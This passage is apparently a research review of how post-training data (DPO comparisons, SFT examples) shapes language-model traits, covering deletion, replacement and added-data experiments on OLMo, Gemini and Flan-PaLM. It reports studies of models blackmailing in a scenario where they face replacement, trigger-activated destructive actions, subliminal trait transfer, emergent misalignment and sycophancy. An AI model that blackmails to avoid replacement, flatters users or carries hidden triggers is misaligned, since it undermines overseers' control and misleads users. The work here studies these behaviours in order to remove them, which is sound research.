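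One prediction did concern new prompts. The method found groups of comparisons that rewarded complying with unsafe requests, often with a fictional setting as the excuse. As predicted, models refused fewer harmful requests on standard safety benchmarks after DPO. Bhalla and colleagues saw this in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so DPO seems to have reduced refusal in general. Ai2 (2026), which made the dataset, accepts that preference training had this effect on its model and says Goodfire traced "part of the regression" to these examples.

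The method also found behaviours that nobody had a test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a group of comparisons about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred response contained the scene and the rejected one was a refusal, and after DPO the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. In another group, the preferred responses praised users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics. Scores on general sycophancy tests hardly changed after DPO, but the model flattered users more when they asked questions of this kind.

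Such predictions strengthen the causal claim because they could have failed. A known failure can be linked to parts of a large dataset in many ways, so a researcher who already knows the outcome can choose the link that fits. Researchers predicting from the data alone have to get the direction right without that help, and for the fish stories there was no known failure to work back from. But Bhalla and colleagues do not describe fixing their predictions before seeing any results, so they could still have tuned details such as the size of the groups to the outcome.

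Correct predictions about many values may also reflect a single change in the model. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted how DPO would change OLMo 3's values, meaning general considerations such as playfulness or sensitivity about mental health that shape its answers. They used the same preferred-minus-rejected vectors as Xiao and Aranguri and measured how far these pointed towards each value. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.74. But the model had become less inclined to refuse, and many values rise or fall with refusal, so Sun and colleagues conclude that their method was probably detecting little more than the change in refusal.

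The vectors can also predict a change in the wrong direction. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* applied the method to Anthropic's comparisons about harmlessness. The preferred responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted a safer model, but the model became less safe. Even the preferred responses were far less safe than what the model would have written by itself, and training moved it towards them. Correctly labeled comparisons can therefore make a model less safe, and neither a search for mislabeled data nor the activation ranking would find them.

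Knowing which data will teach a behaviour is also not enough to remove it. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four of the prompt-specific behaviours, and only one, inventing web links on sensitive topics, fell by a statistically significant amount. They searched the DPO data for telltale words to find and delete the questionable fan fiction, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. The remaining DPO comparisons that rewarded fan fiction in general may have been enough to strengthen what the model had already learned from those examples.

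For harmful requests, adjusting the reward to favour refusal worked more consistently than deleting examples, probably because it also trains the model to refuse, as reversing a label does.

Deletion should also work less well when the signal behind a behaviour is spread thinly through a dataset. In *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a 1% sample of the data gave much the same predictions as the whole, so the signal was not confined to a few bad examples. Deleting the top 8% of such a dataset could leave most of the signal in place. For most behaviours OLMo picked up during SFT, targeted deletion did no better than random deletion, according to *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*.

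## OLMo 3: deleting suspect examples had little effect

In an experiment published in July 2026, Rosser and Lee picked seven habits that OLMo 3 7B seemed to acquire during SFT, such as telling upset users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they deleted the training examples that looked most responsible and retrained the model. For most of the habits, this did no better than deleting examples at random, though they had expected it to work.

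A null result (no detected effect) is harder to interpret than a success. There may be no small set of examples responsible for the failure, or there may be one that the ranking missed. It is also possible that the ranking found the set, but the test was not sensitive enough to detect the effect of removing it.

### A small-scale SFT run

Rosser and Lee took the version of OLMo 3 7B from just before SFT and trained it on about 25,000 examples, 1% of Ai2's SFT dataset. To save computing time, they used LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The result was only a rough copy of the SFT model that Ai2 released. 49% of the copy's answers were scored as usable as an assistant's reply, compared with 98% for Ai2's SFT model and 14.5% for the starting model.

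They looked for habits by questioning the model themselves and by using SURF, an automated search tool introduced in *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026). SURF writes prompts from random combinations of attributes, scores the model's responses for a given kind of failure, and reuses the attributes that produced the worst responses. The habits on the final list were using bold type and other formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, validating feelings, and refusing harmful requests while redirecting the user. They tested each habit with 100 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers.

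Four methods ranked the training examples for each habit:

- An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read every example and scored it from −5 to 5.
- A probe, here a simple classifier on the model's activations, learned to separate answers written to show the habit from answers written to avoid it. It then scored the training examples.
- An activation method, adapted from Goodfire's, measured how SFT had shifted the model's activations on each example and compared this with the shift on prompts that bring out the habit.
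- Influence functions estimated each example's effect from the model's gradients.

### Deleting the top-ranked examples

For each ranking, Rosser and Lee deleted the top 10% of examples (about 2,500) and repeated SFT from the same starting point, then did the same with the top 25%. At 10%, refusal was the only habit that targeted deletion clearly reduced more than random deletion did. Results at 25% were broadly similar.

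The most surprising result involved the phrase "your feelings are valid". Deleting 2,500 examples chosen to target this phrase did not make the model use it any less. Only 50 of the 25,000 examples (0.2%) contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern".

Rosser and Lee don't report how many of those 50 were among the 2,500, and the AI judge could have missed some. It was instructed to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signals, such as deference to the user and excessive hedging. These signals weren't specific to validating feelings, so a deferential answer about something else could have outranked a sympathetic one. A simpler test would be to find the 50 examples with a keyword search and delete those.

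After deletion guided by the probe's ranking, the model cited ethical frameworks much less. But it also scored like the starting model on all the other habits, so SFT seemed to have done a poor job of turning it into an assistant. If Rosser and Lee had measured only ethical frameworks, the deletion would have looked like a success.

They also deleted progressively more examples, using the AI judge's ranking for presenting both sides. The habit declined, but it declined just as much when they deleted examples at random. Deleting data can also shorten training, so some decline is expected whichever examples are deleted.

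### Refusal and the add-back test

However, deleting the examples that the AI judge or the probe ranked highest reduced refusal more than deleting random examples did. This fits the OLMo 2 result, although Xiao and Aranguri deleted DPO comparisons instead of SFT examples.

Rosser and Lee then tested whether adding refusal examples would increase refusal. Training the starting model only on coding problems did not increase refusal at all. When they retrained with both the coding problems and the 25% of examples ranked highest for refusal, refusal rose above its level in the model trained without the top 10%.

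Adding examples back tests whether they are enough to produce a behaviour. If several sources are each enough, deleting one may change little because the others remain, but adding one back without the others will still show its effect.

The add-back test needs a control that adds the same number of random examples to the coding problems. A random quarter of the full dataset would contain about a quarter of its refusals, which might restore some of the behaviour. Rosser and Lee describe no such control. They did find that training only on reasoning and science problems left refusal unchanged too, so not just any SFT data restores refusal.

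Other deletion experiments on safety have had mixed results. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) deleted the 20% of examples in a large SFT dataset whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses. Across three random seeds and three model families, the models resisted jailbreaks better than models trained after random deletion. Using an AI judge to find unsafe content in the same data helped much less, because many of the examples that weakened safety looked harmless. Luo and colleagues deleted only 2.5% of their SFT data and saw little effect on refusal, so the size of the deletion may matter as well as the choice of examples.

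### Checking that the method can find anything

A search may find nothing because the search is faulty. A positive control checks for this by running the same procedure on a case where the cause is known. If the procedure misses the known cause, its other null results are weak evidence that there was nothing to find.

Rosser and Lee based their control on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.72% of the time across 100 answers to each of eight test questions. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to delete.

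| How the deleted examples were chosen | Finance examples left | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing deleted | 6,000 of 12,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 2,981 of 6,000 | 13.94% |
| Influence functions | 1,751 of 6,000 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 1,942 of 6,000 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 1,417 of 6,000 | 2.65% |
| AI judge | 163 of 6,000 | 0% |
| Known source | 0 of 6,000 | 0% |

The judge and the probe clearly passed, but influence functions beat random deletion by only 1.8 points, about what chance variation in the sampled answers could produce. So their failure to find responsible examples in the OLMo 3 data is weak evidence that there were none.

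The influence functions also removed more finance examples than the activation method, but left twice the rate of misaligned answers. The examples the activation method removed may have been more harmful, or the difference may be chance variation between training runs.

This control is much easier than the real task. Half of the mixture came from the harmful source, a careful reader could recognise most of it, and the methods could delete as many examples as that source contained. Passing it shows that the judge and the probe can find a large, obvious cause, but not that they can find 50 examples among 25,000. A control closer to the real task would plant 50 examples of a new habit in the SFT data and check whether the methods remove the habit.

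The refusal result partly fills this gap. Rosser and Lee tested refusal with the same dataset, model, methods and deletion sizes as the other habits, so the procedure can work in this setting when the responsible examples are distinctive enough.

Even a working procedure can miss small effects. Each model answered 100 questions, and the habit appears in about half of the answers, so two models would have to differ by roughly 14 percentage points before sampling error became an unlikely explanation. Variation between training runs raises that threshold further. The null results are therefore evidence against large effects of targeted deletion, but they don't rule out modest ones.

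### Coding problems alone, and text without bold type

If a habit depends on a few examples, training without those examples should not produce it. Rosser and Lee trained the starting model only on coding problems, and separately only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the habits still appeared, including the liberal lean and the tendency to present both sides. The habits of using bold type and validating feelings also appeared, but less strongly than after training on the full mix.

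In an earlier experiment, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) found something similar for the general ability to follow instructions. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, they trained base models on a single narrow task and compared these models' answers to varied requests with those of a model trained on varied instructions. The table shows how often each model's answers won these comparisons.

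| Training data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B (February 2024) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python snippets | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems could write a recipe on request. The base models seem to have had the ability to answer instructions before this training. Given an instruction, they already rated its real answer above the answer to a different instruction about 75 to 80% of the time, about as often as instruction-trained models did. The chess results show that not every kind of training data brings this ability out.

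Rosser and Lee also tried editing the examples instead of deleting them. Bold type is the easiest of the seven habits to locate, because the training text marks it with double asterisks. They removed every double asterisk and retrained the model, but it used bold type in as many of its answers as before.

This is the most disputed of their results. A commenter who attempted a quick replication with Claude's help found that removing bold type from the right data did reduce the model's use of it. The commenter understood Rosser and Lee to have edited only the coding examples, although their write-up describes stripping the training data in general. If they did edit only the coding examples, the model could still have learned to use bold type from the remaining data, which could explain the null result.

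The replication also failed to reproduce the size of the original change. Rosser and Lee found bold type in 29% of answers before SFT and 96% after it. The commenter's starting model already used bold type in 69% of answers when its prompts followed the chat format, perhaps because the test questions were different. The commenter warned that this quick attempt could contain subtle errors and asked for the original code. The replication is weak evidence about whether bold type can be removed until someone repeats the test with the same questions and a clear record of which examples were edited.

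### Spread thinly, or there already

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for why deletion had little effect. The first is that SFT does teach these habits, but nearly every example contributes a little. Deleting the top 10% of a ranking would then remove only slightly more of the signal than deleting a random 10%.

There is some precedent for this. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted hidden traits in training data, and the traits survived 11 defences applied to the data, including paraphrasing every example with another model.

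The second explanation is that the model had the habits before SFT, as part of an assistant character it could already play but rarely did. Almost any SFT would then make it play that character more consistently, and so show the habits more often.

A calculation shows how this could look like learning. Suppose that, both before and after SFT, the model presents both sides in 60% of the answers where it behaves as an assistant, and never does so otherwise. Given the shares of usable answers that Rosser and Lee measured, SFT would raise the overall rate from 9% (0.6 × 14.5%) to 29% (0.6 × 49%) without teaching the model anything about presenting both sides. Deleting examples that present both sides would then have no special effect.

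Both explanations predict that targeted and random deletion will give similar results, so the deletion experiment cannot show which is right. To compare the model before and after SFT more closely, Rosser and Lee counted only usable answers and, in a separate test, started the pre-SFT model's reasoning with "Okay," to steer it towards answering. These changes brought the pre-SFT model closer to the SFT model on most habits and closed the gap completely on some. A clear gap remained for bold type, validating feelings and refusal, the three habits that coding problems alone had brought out least. Starting with "Okay," did not increase refusal.

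In another test, they took answers from Ai2's released SFT model, cut them off just before a habit appeared, and had the pre-SFT model continue them. The pre-SFT model also showed most of the habits, but refusal and validating feelings seemed to have been learned during SFT. The test may exaggerate how much the pre-SFT model had already learned, because the opening of the SFT model's answer can lead into the habit.

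OLMo 3's training history makes the second explanation plausible. Between pretraining on general text and SFT, Ai2 trained the model on 100 billion tokens of selected data, a stage called midtraining. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), this data included 1.1 billion tokens from the SFT dataset of an earlier model, Tülu 3, and 5 billion from an older instruction collection. About 8 billion more were reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem step by step. The Tülu 3 portion alone had about 1.45 million documents, nearly 60 times as many as Rosser and Lee used for SFT. They could delete examples from their own SFT data, but the model had already trained on the midtraining data.

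O'Brien, who works on training methods at Geodesic Research, made a similar point in a comment on their results. He thinks a meaningful part of the midtraining data resembles the final SFT mix, and he reports that a former leader of OLMo's post-training said the boundary between the two stages is blurring.

A commenter who had worked on *Phantom Transfer* suggested combining the two explanations. Cues spread across the data in ways no reader would recognise could bring out a particular character, along with that character's preferences. Deleting examples that display a preference would not remove the cues. Rosser and Lee's team thought this was reasonable for SFT, but suspected that the planted traits in *Phantom Transfer* come from a slight slant in each example that an expert on the subject could detect.

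### Starting before midtraining

Starting SFT from a version of the model that has not been through midtraining helps to separate the explanations. If coding problems carry faint traces of every habit, they should teach those habits to this earlier version. They should work less well on it if they mostly bring out a character that midtraining helped to form.

Rosser and Lee repeated SFT on a version of OLMo 3 from before midtraining. This version gave usable answers only 0.6% of the time, and starting its reasoning with "Okay," did not help. After four times as much SFT as before, it became a coherent assistant with mostly the same habits. Training on a narrow part of the data fell further short of full SFT than it had with the midtrained model, as the second explanation predicts. But an earlier model also has more to learn about being an assistant, and narrow data may be a poor way to teach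 this.

Starting from this version, they repeated the deletion experiment for two habits, presenting both sides and validating feelings. Deletion worked somewhat better than before, especially for validating feelings at 10%, so midtraining may explain part of the original null result. But models that showed less of a habit often gave fewer usable answers too, so some of the improvement could come from generally worse training.

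Validating feelings is still the hardest case to explain. Rosser and Lee's tests suggest that SFT taught it, and few examples state it openly, yet deleting the suspect examples had little effect when they started from the midtrained model. The examples could be teaching it in ways that the rankings did not capture, such as through a generally sympathetic tone.

### How far the null result extends

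Rosser and Lee tested one 7-billion-parameter model, using about 1% of its SFT data and a form of training that takes little compute. Filtering SFT data also worked surprisingly poorly for Google's Gemini, according to *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail*. Some readers thought Rosser and Lee's title, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, was too broad. The team agreed that the experiment does not apply to filtering pretraining data, where a developer could remove a subject before the model trains on it.

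Luo and colleagues make a different objection. Experiments like this one test both whether the ranking found the right examples and whether deletion is a strong enough edit to show it. They edited the examples ranked as most influential on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions, then trained four models. Deleting those examples, or doubling their weight, had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in those examples had larger and more lasting effects than rewriting responses in random examples. A ranking can therefore find examples worth editing even when deleting them has little effect.

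The null result may also not apply to failures in which a model uses an ordinary behaviour at the wrong time. Murray and colleagues traced many such failures in Tülu 3 to identifiable parts of its SFT data. To illustrate how these failures arise, they describe a coding dataset whose unusually formal prompts teach a model to treat formal language as a request for code. Removing or rewriting that dataset would probably not stop the model from writing code, but it could stop the model from doing so in response to formal wording.

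## Gemini: replacing responses worked where deleting them did not

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that deleting SFT examples often fails to remove an unwanted trait from Gemini, much as Rosser and Lee found with OLMo 3. In an informal study published in June 2026, the team instead kept the prompts and replaced the responses with those of another teacher model. For two of the three traits it studied, replacing a small set of responses removed the trait, while deleting the same examples had almost no effect.

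The team concentrated on SFT because of its earlier result in Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*. The team had applied only SFT to pretrained versions of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared them with the released models. Their scores on a range of safety tests were very similar, so most of these traits seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, not from later reinforcement learning. The team does not extend this claim to other model families.

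### Three traits, one set of prompts

An AI judge scored each of the three traits:

- Date doubt: 800 prompts ask for summaries of documents dated 2026. The score is the share of answers in which the model expresses doubt, in its reasoning or its output, that the year really is 2026.
- Blackmail: the model faces a contrived scenario that gives it a chance to blackmail someone. In the original version of this test, as Fortune (2025) reported, a model facing replacement could threaten to expose an engineer's affair. The score is the share of answers that attempt blackmail.
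- Negative emotion: the user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong, and the judge rates the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10. The team adapted this test from *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026).

The team then drew 10,000 random prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data, which has about 2.3 million examples according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). The team assembled four sets of responses to these prompts. One was the set OLMo 3 had trained on, written by the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote a new set. The team trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set and ran the three tests.

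The base model and the prompts stay the same, so any difference between these models comes from the responses or from chance. If a trait appeared regardless of who wrote the responses, it would have to come from the pretrained model or the prompts.

### Two traits followed the teacher

Flash learned date doubt and blackmail from Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses but not from OLMo's. Among Kimi, GLM and Gemini, teachers that scored higher on either trait also tended to produce students that scored higher on it. With only three teachers, however, random student scores would fall in the same order as the teachers' one time in six.

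The students doubted the date less often than their teachers did but blackmailed more often. In other experiments, too, students picked up only some of their teachers' traits. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), students trained on the same prompts picked up the length of their teachers' reasoning and answers, but the teacher with the highest test score produced the student with the lowest. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a teacher learned to take destructive actions mainly when a trigger phrase was present, and its students picked up none of this behavior.

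DeepSeek-R1, which wrote part of the OLMo data, blackmailed 79% of the time in the 2025 test that Fortune described, yet Flash did not learn to blackmail from that data. Both results can be right, because the new test is a modified version of the 2025 one and QwQ-32B wrote some of the responses. But the team did not test either teacher, so it is unknown whether the student trained on OLMo data also behaved like its teachers.

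Low blackmail scores can also reflect a lack of ability. OLMo 3 almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail, so its low score is weak evidence that it would decline one. Flash trained on OLMo's responses noticed the opportunity slightly less often than the other versions of Flash. It was also the least likely to attempt blackmail when it noticed, so ability doesn't explain the whole difference.

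Gemini may not be the only model that doubts the date. A reader of the Google DeepMind post ran a quick test on Gemma, Google's family of open models, and found that it did not doubt the date much more than Qwen did.

Negative emotion behaved differently from the other two traits. It fell when the team trained Flash on OLMo's prompts instead of Gemini's own SFT data, and the choice of teacher made no significant difference. The Gemini prompts might provoke the emotion, or Gemini's data might contain frustrated responses that only those prompts elicit. The pretrained model also seems to matter, because OLMo 3 trained on OLMo data expressed much less negative emotion than Flash trained on the same data. Soligo and colleagues had found little difference between the pretrained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. In their tests, later training increased distress in Gemma and reduced it in the other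 two.

### Replacing and deleting the same examples

To find out which responses mattered, the team mixed the Gemini and OLMo sets. It first chose the Gemini or OLMo response at random for each prompt, in varying proportions. Date doubt rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses. It took fewer Gemini responses to produce blackmail, and those results were noisier. These mixtures also serve as a random-edit control, since they show what effect to expect from replacing any given number of responses at random.

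The team then selected prompts by guessing what might matter. An AI judge picked out 734 prompts for which the Gemini or the OLMo response mentioned a date, and 540 for which either response involved roleplay. For most such selections, the team trained four models:

- Gemini responses throughout, except OLMo's for the selected prompts
- Gemini responses throughout, with the selected prompts deleted
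- OLMo responses throughout, except Gemini's for the selected prompts
- OLMo responses throughout, with the selected prompts deleted

Replacing Gemini's responses with OLMo's on the 734 date prompts removed date doubt, and doing so on the 540 roleplay prompts removed blackmail. Deleting the same prompts instead left each trait almost as common as before. Conversely, training a model on Gemini's responses to the date prompts and OLMo's responses to the rest was enough to produce date doubt. Using Gemini's responses for only the roleplay prompts was enough to produce blackmail.

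To see how this can happen, suppose every Gemini response implies a model that doubts dates, no OLMo response does, and training produces a weighted average. Responses that mention a date bear directly on the question, so let each count 50 times as much as any other. The 734 date examples then have a combined weight of 36,700, and the other 9,266 examples have a combined weight of 9,266.

| Date examples | Other examples | Weighted share implying doubt |
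| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | Gemini | 100% |
| Deleted | Gemini | 100% |
| OLMo | Gemini | 20% |
| Gemini | OLMo | 80% |
| Deleted | OLMo | 0% |

Deleting responses removes 80% of the evidence for doubt, but all the remaining evidence still supports it. Replacing them adds strong evidence against it. If the examples' effects added up, deletion would have removed most of the trait, so its failure suggests that training works more like an average here. A modest amount of consistent data seems to be enough to set the behaviour.

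It is less obvious why training on a response that mentions no date would lead a model to doubt dates. The team suggests that the doubt fits the rest of Gemini's character. For example, training on a response that expresses suspicion about a user's document could make a model more likely to doubt the date on it.

The evidence that specific examples matter is stronger for date doubt than for blackmail. None of the other selections changed date doubt more than random replacement would, but almost all of them changed blackmail. One selection contained only 89 prompts from the safety dataset WildGuardMix that had drawn a refusal from Gemini or OLMo. Adding Gemini's responses to these prompts to otherwise OLMo data increased blackmail, although they made up less than 1% of the examples. Many different parts of the Gemini data seem able to teach blackmail. The team attributes Gemini's blackmail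 to its tendency to play along with fictional roles, and other selections may also contain some roleplay.

The team calls these results preliminary and reports no repeated runs. The "four runs" per selection are one model for each of the four conditions, and the charts don't give exact rates. Results from a single model can be misleading. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, removing one of 1,200 training examples moved one student's score from 8.8% to 27.8%. Date doubt rises smoothly across the random mixtures, which suggests that chance variation is fairly small for that trait. The blackmail results are noisier and call for more caution, especially the effect of the 89 prompts.

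### Which explanations survive

Before the experiments, the team listed seven possible reasons why filtering fails.

| Explanation | What it claims | After the experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild examples | Examples too faint for the filter to catch teach the trait | Still plausible |
| Subliminal learning | The teacher's text carries the trait even when its content is unrelated | Weakened |
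| Character from pretraining | SFT identifies the model as Gemini, and it adopts what it learned about Gemini in pretraining | Simple versions weakened |
| Character from SFT | The model infers what sort of assistant would write all the responses, and that assistant has the trait | Still plausible |
| Missing guidance | The SFT prompts don't settle how to behave in the test, so pretrained habits take over | Unlikely for date doubt and blackmail, open for negative emotion |
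| Bad prompts | Certain prompts bring out the trait, even with good responses | Unlikely for date doubt and blackmail, open for negative emotion |
| Fixed by pretraining | Any SFT data would produce the trait | Wrong for date doubt and blackmail |

The last three explanations all fit poorly with the results on date doubt and blackmail, because changing only the responses made these traits appear or disappear. The team doubts that the model adopts a ready-made Gemini character from pretraining, because a single character should have all three traits, and negative emotion did not follow the same pattern as the other two.

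In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's preference, such as a favourite animal, from teacher-written data that never mentions it. Early experiments found this only between models with the same starting weights. The team considers its results evidence against subliminal learning as the explanation because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights.

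That argument is weaker than it was in June. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found subliminal transfer between small models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture, though it was much weaker than between identical models. In one family, 97% of students beat every control when teacher and student were the same model, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and data order, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The two Gemini models are also related, since Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes Flash as built on Gemini 3 Pro.

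The targeted replacements are better evidence against an explanation based only on subliminal learning. If the trait were passed on only through a signal unrelated to content, replacing 734 date examples should have had no more effect than replacing 734 random ones, but it had far more. Such a signal could still help the trait survive deletion, because thousands of Gemini responses remain in the data.

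That leaves two possible explanations: mild examples and a character inferred from SFT. The second is close to the assistant character that Rosser and Lee suggested for OLMo 3. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out the theory behind it. In this account, each training example is evidence about which character the assistant is, so a filter that removes every expression of doubt about the date would leave thousands of other clues.

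The team sees the gradual effect of the random mixtures as slight evidence for this account. But mild examples scattered through the data would also have a gradual effect, so the result doesn't favor either explanation. The increase in blackmail from 89 prompts involving refusals is somewhat easier to explain with an inferred character, since refusals are unlikely to contain mild blackmail.

Even careful readers may not recognise the examples that carry a trait. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to build thousands of ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of 64 identified a side effect in 63% of trials, when guessing would give 50%. A leading language model did so in 86%. The search favoured datasets with effects that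 are hard to predict, so people would probably do better with typical data.

### Control or cause

Replacing a response deletes one example and adds another. The effect of replacement therefore splits into two parts:

F(replaced) − F(original) = [F(deleted) − F(original)] + [F(replaced) − F(deleted)]

The first bracket is the effect of deletion, which was close to zero. Nearly all of the fall in date doubt therefore comes from the second bracket, the effect of adding 734 OLMo responses to a dataset that no longer contained Gemini's. This means the OLMo responses can suppress date doubt, but not that the Gemini responses they replaced were its only cause.

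How much of the effect is credited to each step, however, depends on their order. In the weighted example, adding the OLMo responses while keeping all of Gemini's would lower the share implying doubt from 100% to 56%. Then deleting Gemini's date responses would lower it to 20%. Removing examples can have a large effect once the data includes opposing examples, even if removal alone has no effect. The team could check this by training one more model on both sets of date responses.

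Adding evidence against a trait, like reversing labels, can work regardless of where the trait came from. Soligo and colleagues used DPO to train a Gemma model on 280 comparisons between calm and distressed answers to number puzzles, none of which had been part of its original training. The share of its responses showing high frustration fell from 35% to 0.3%. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave Gemini 3 Flash traits that the team had chosen, and example chats that displayed a trait were effective even on unfamiliar prompts.

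Replacement may also have a stronger effect because of who wrote the new text. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compared a teacher's text with a student's own rewrites of the same content. Averaged over three training runs, the teacher's version instilled two traits, concern for animals and self-preservation, more strongly. OLMo's responses are probably less like Flash's own writing than Gemini 3.1 Pro's are, so each one may change Flash more than the response it replaced did.

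The reverse run is better evidence about the cause. Gemini's date responses were enough to cause date doubt, even when the other 9,266 responses came from OLMo and presumably counteracted it. The team also calls the date responses necessary, because the trait disappeared when they were replaced. But they weren't necessary in the more usual sense, because the trait survived when they were deleted, since the rest of the Gemini data could also produce it.

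It is also unclear what in the date responses taught the model to doubt the date. The AI judge selected any response that mentioned a date, whether or not it questioned the date, and OLMo's replacements differ from Gemini's responses in style, reasoning and much else. A more controlled test would have Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite its own date responses twice, once with only the doubt removed and once with the doubt left in.

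A developer who only wants to remove the trait can ignore most of this. Replacing 7% of the responses would be an easy fix if it also worked in the full training process.

### The comparison with activation patching

The team compares replacement to activation patching, a method for finding which parts of a trained network matter for a behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on both, copy one internal activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run, and check whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. They often prefer patching to ablation, which sets the activation to zero, because patching changes one thing and keeps the network closer to its normal state. Replacing responses has a similar advantage over deleting them, because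 the prompts and the dataset size stay the same.

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves a result for an idealised network that closely matches the Gemini pattern. In this network, the output is the sum of the components' contributions. Patching a component changes the output by the difference between its contributions on two inputs, while ablating it changes the output by its contribution on one. When several components carry the same information, patching any one of them can flip the decision even though ablating any one does not. Patching then overstates the component's importance and ablation understates it. If training data behaves the same way, the 734 date responses matter less than replacing them suggests and more than deleting them suggests.

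The analogy is imperfect, partly because a patch alters one computation in a finished network, whereas replacing a response alters what the network learns, which can change the effect of every other example. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe circuits in which either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, so patching out one has no effect. In the Gemini data, the remaining responses were also enough to produce the trait, yet replacing the others with OLMo's removed it. OLMo's responses must therefore have counteracted the trait, which a simple circuit of this kind cannot represent.

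Patching can also mislead about causes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that changing part of an activation can alter an answer through a pathway that is normally inactive. Similarly, Flash might learn from OLMo's responses to accept dates in a way unrelated to why it doubted them.

Replacing responses detects only what differs between the two teachers, just as a patch detects only what differs between the two runs. If the team had used another teacher that doubts dates as much as Gemini does, replacing the 734 responses would probably have changed little, and the examples would have looked unimportant.

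## Flan-PaLM: adding data that rewards disagreeing with wrong users

Adding data is often the easiest edit, because the developer can leave the original training data alone. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained four of Google's Flan-PaLM models a little longer on examples in which the right answer does not depend on what the user believes. The three largest stopped endorsing false sums. These models had never had RLHF, so raters' preferences could not have caused the problem, and the success of the added data does not show that the original data had rewarded agreement with users.

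### Sycophancy without raters

PaLM is a base model, and Flan-PaLM is the same model after SFT on a large collection of instructions. Wei and colleagues tested versions with 8 to 540 billion parameters on opinion questions about politics, philosophy and language research. Each prompt included a short biography that revealed the user's view, and they counted how often the model's answer matched that view.

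At 8 billion parameters, Flan-PaLM matched the user's view 26 percentage points more often than PaLM did. The rate also rose with model size, by 19.8 points from the smallest PaLM to the 62-billion-parameter version and by another 10 points from there to the largest. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at identifying which option fits the user, and that instruction data may lead a model to treat an opinion as an instruction.

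The evaluation also included 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the prompt gave no opinion, every Flan-PaLM model except the smallest rejected nearly all of them. When the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who believed the sum, the models tended to change their answer and agree.

### How the added data works

Wei and colleagues built their examples from 17 public datasets that pair a text with a label. For instance, a film review labelled as positive gives a true claim ("this movie is great" has positive sentiment) and a false one (the same text does not have positive sentiment). They randomly chose the true or false version, then randomly chose whether the user agreed with it. The user in each prompt is a professor with a doctorate in linguistics, who gives an opinion on the claim and asks whether the model agrees with the claim.

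| Claim | User's opinion of it | Target answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | Agrees | Agree |
| True | Disagrees | Agree |
| False | Agrees | Disagree |
| False | Disagrees | Disagree |

A model that always agrees with the user gets half of these right, as does one that always disagrees, so a model has to judge the claim itself to get them all right.

The added data works only if the model can tell whether the claims in it are true. Otherwise the targets look random, and the model may learn to answer at random whenever a user gives an opinion. Wei and colleagues therefore tested each model on the claims from 100,000 examples, with the users' opinions removed. For each model, they dropped every example whose claim it got wrong.

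However, the filter does little for a weak model, because with only two options, about half of its guesses are right by luck. If a model knows 60% of the claims and guesses the rest, 80% pass the filter, and a quarter of those are lucky guesses. If it knows only 10%, 55% pass, and more than four fifths of those are lucky guesses.

They mixed the remaining examples with the original instruction data at a ratio of five to one and trained each model for 1,000 steps. Training the smallest model took about 20 minutes on 64 chips.

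### Results and missing tests

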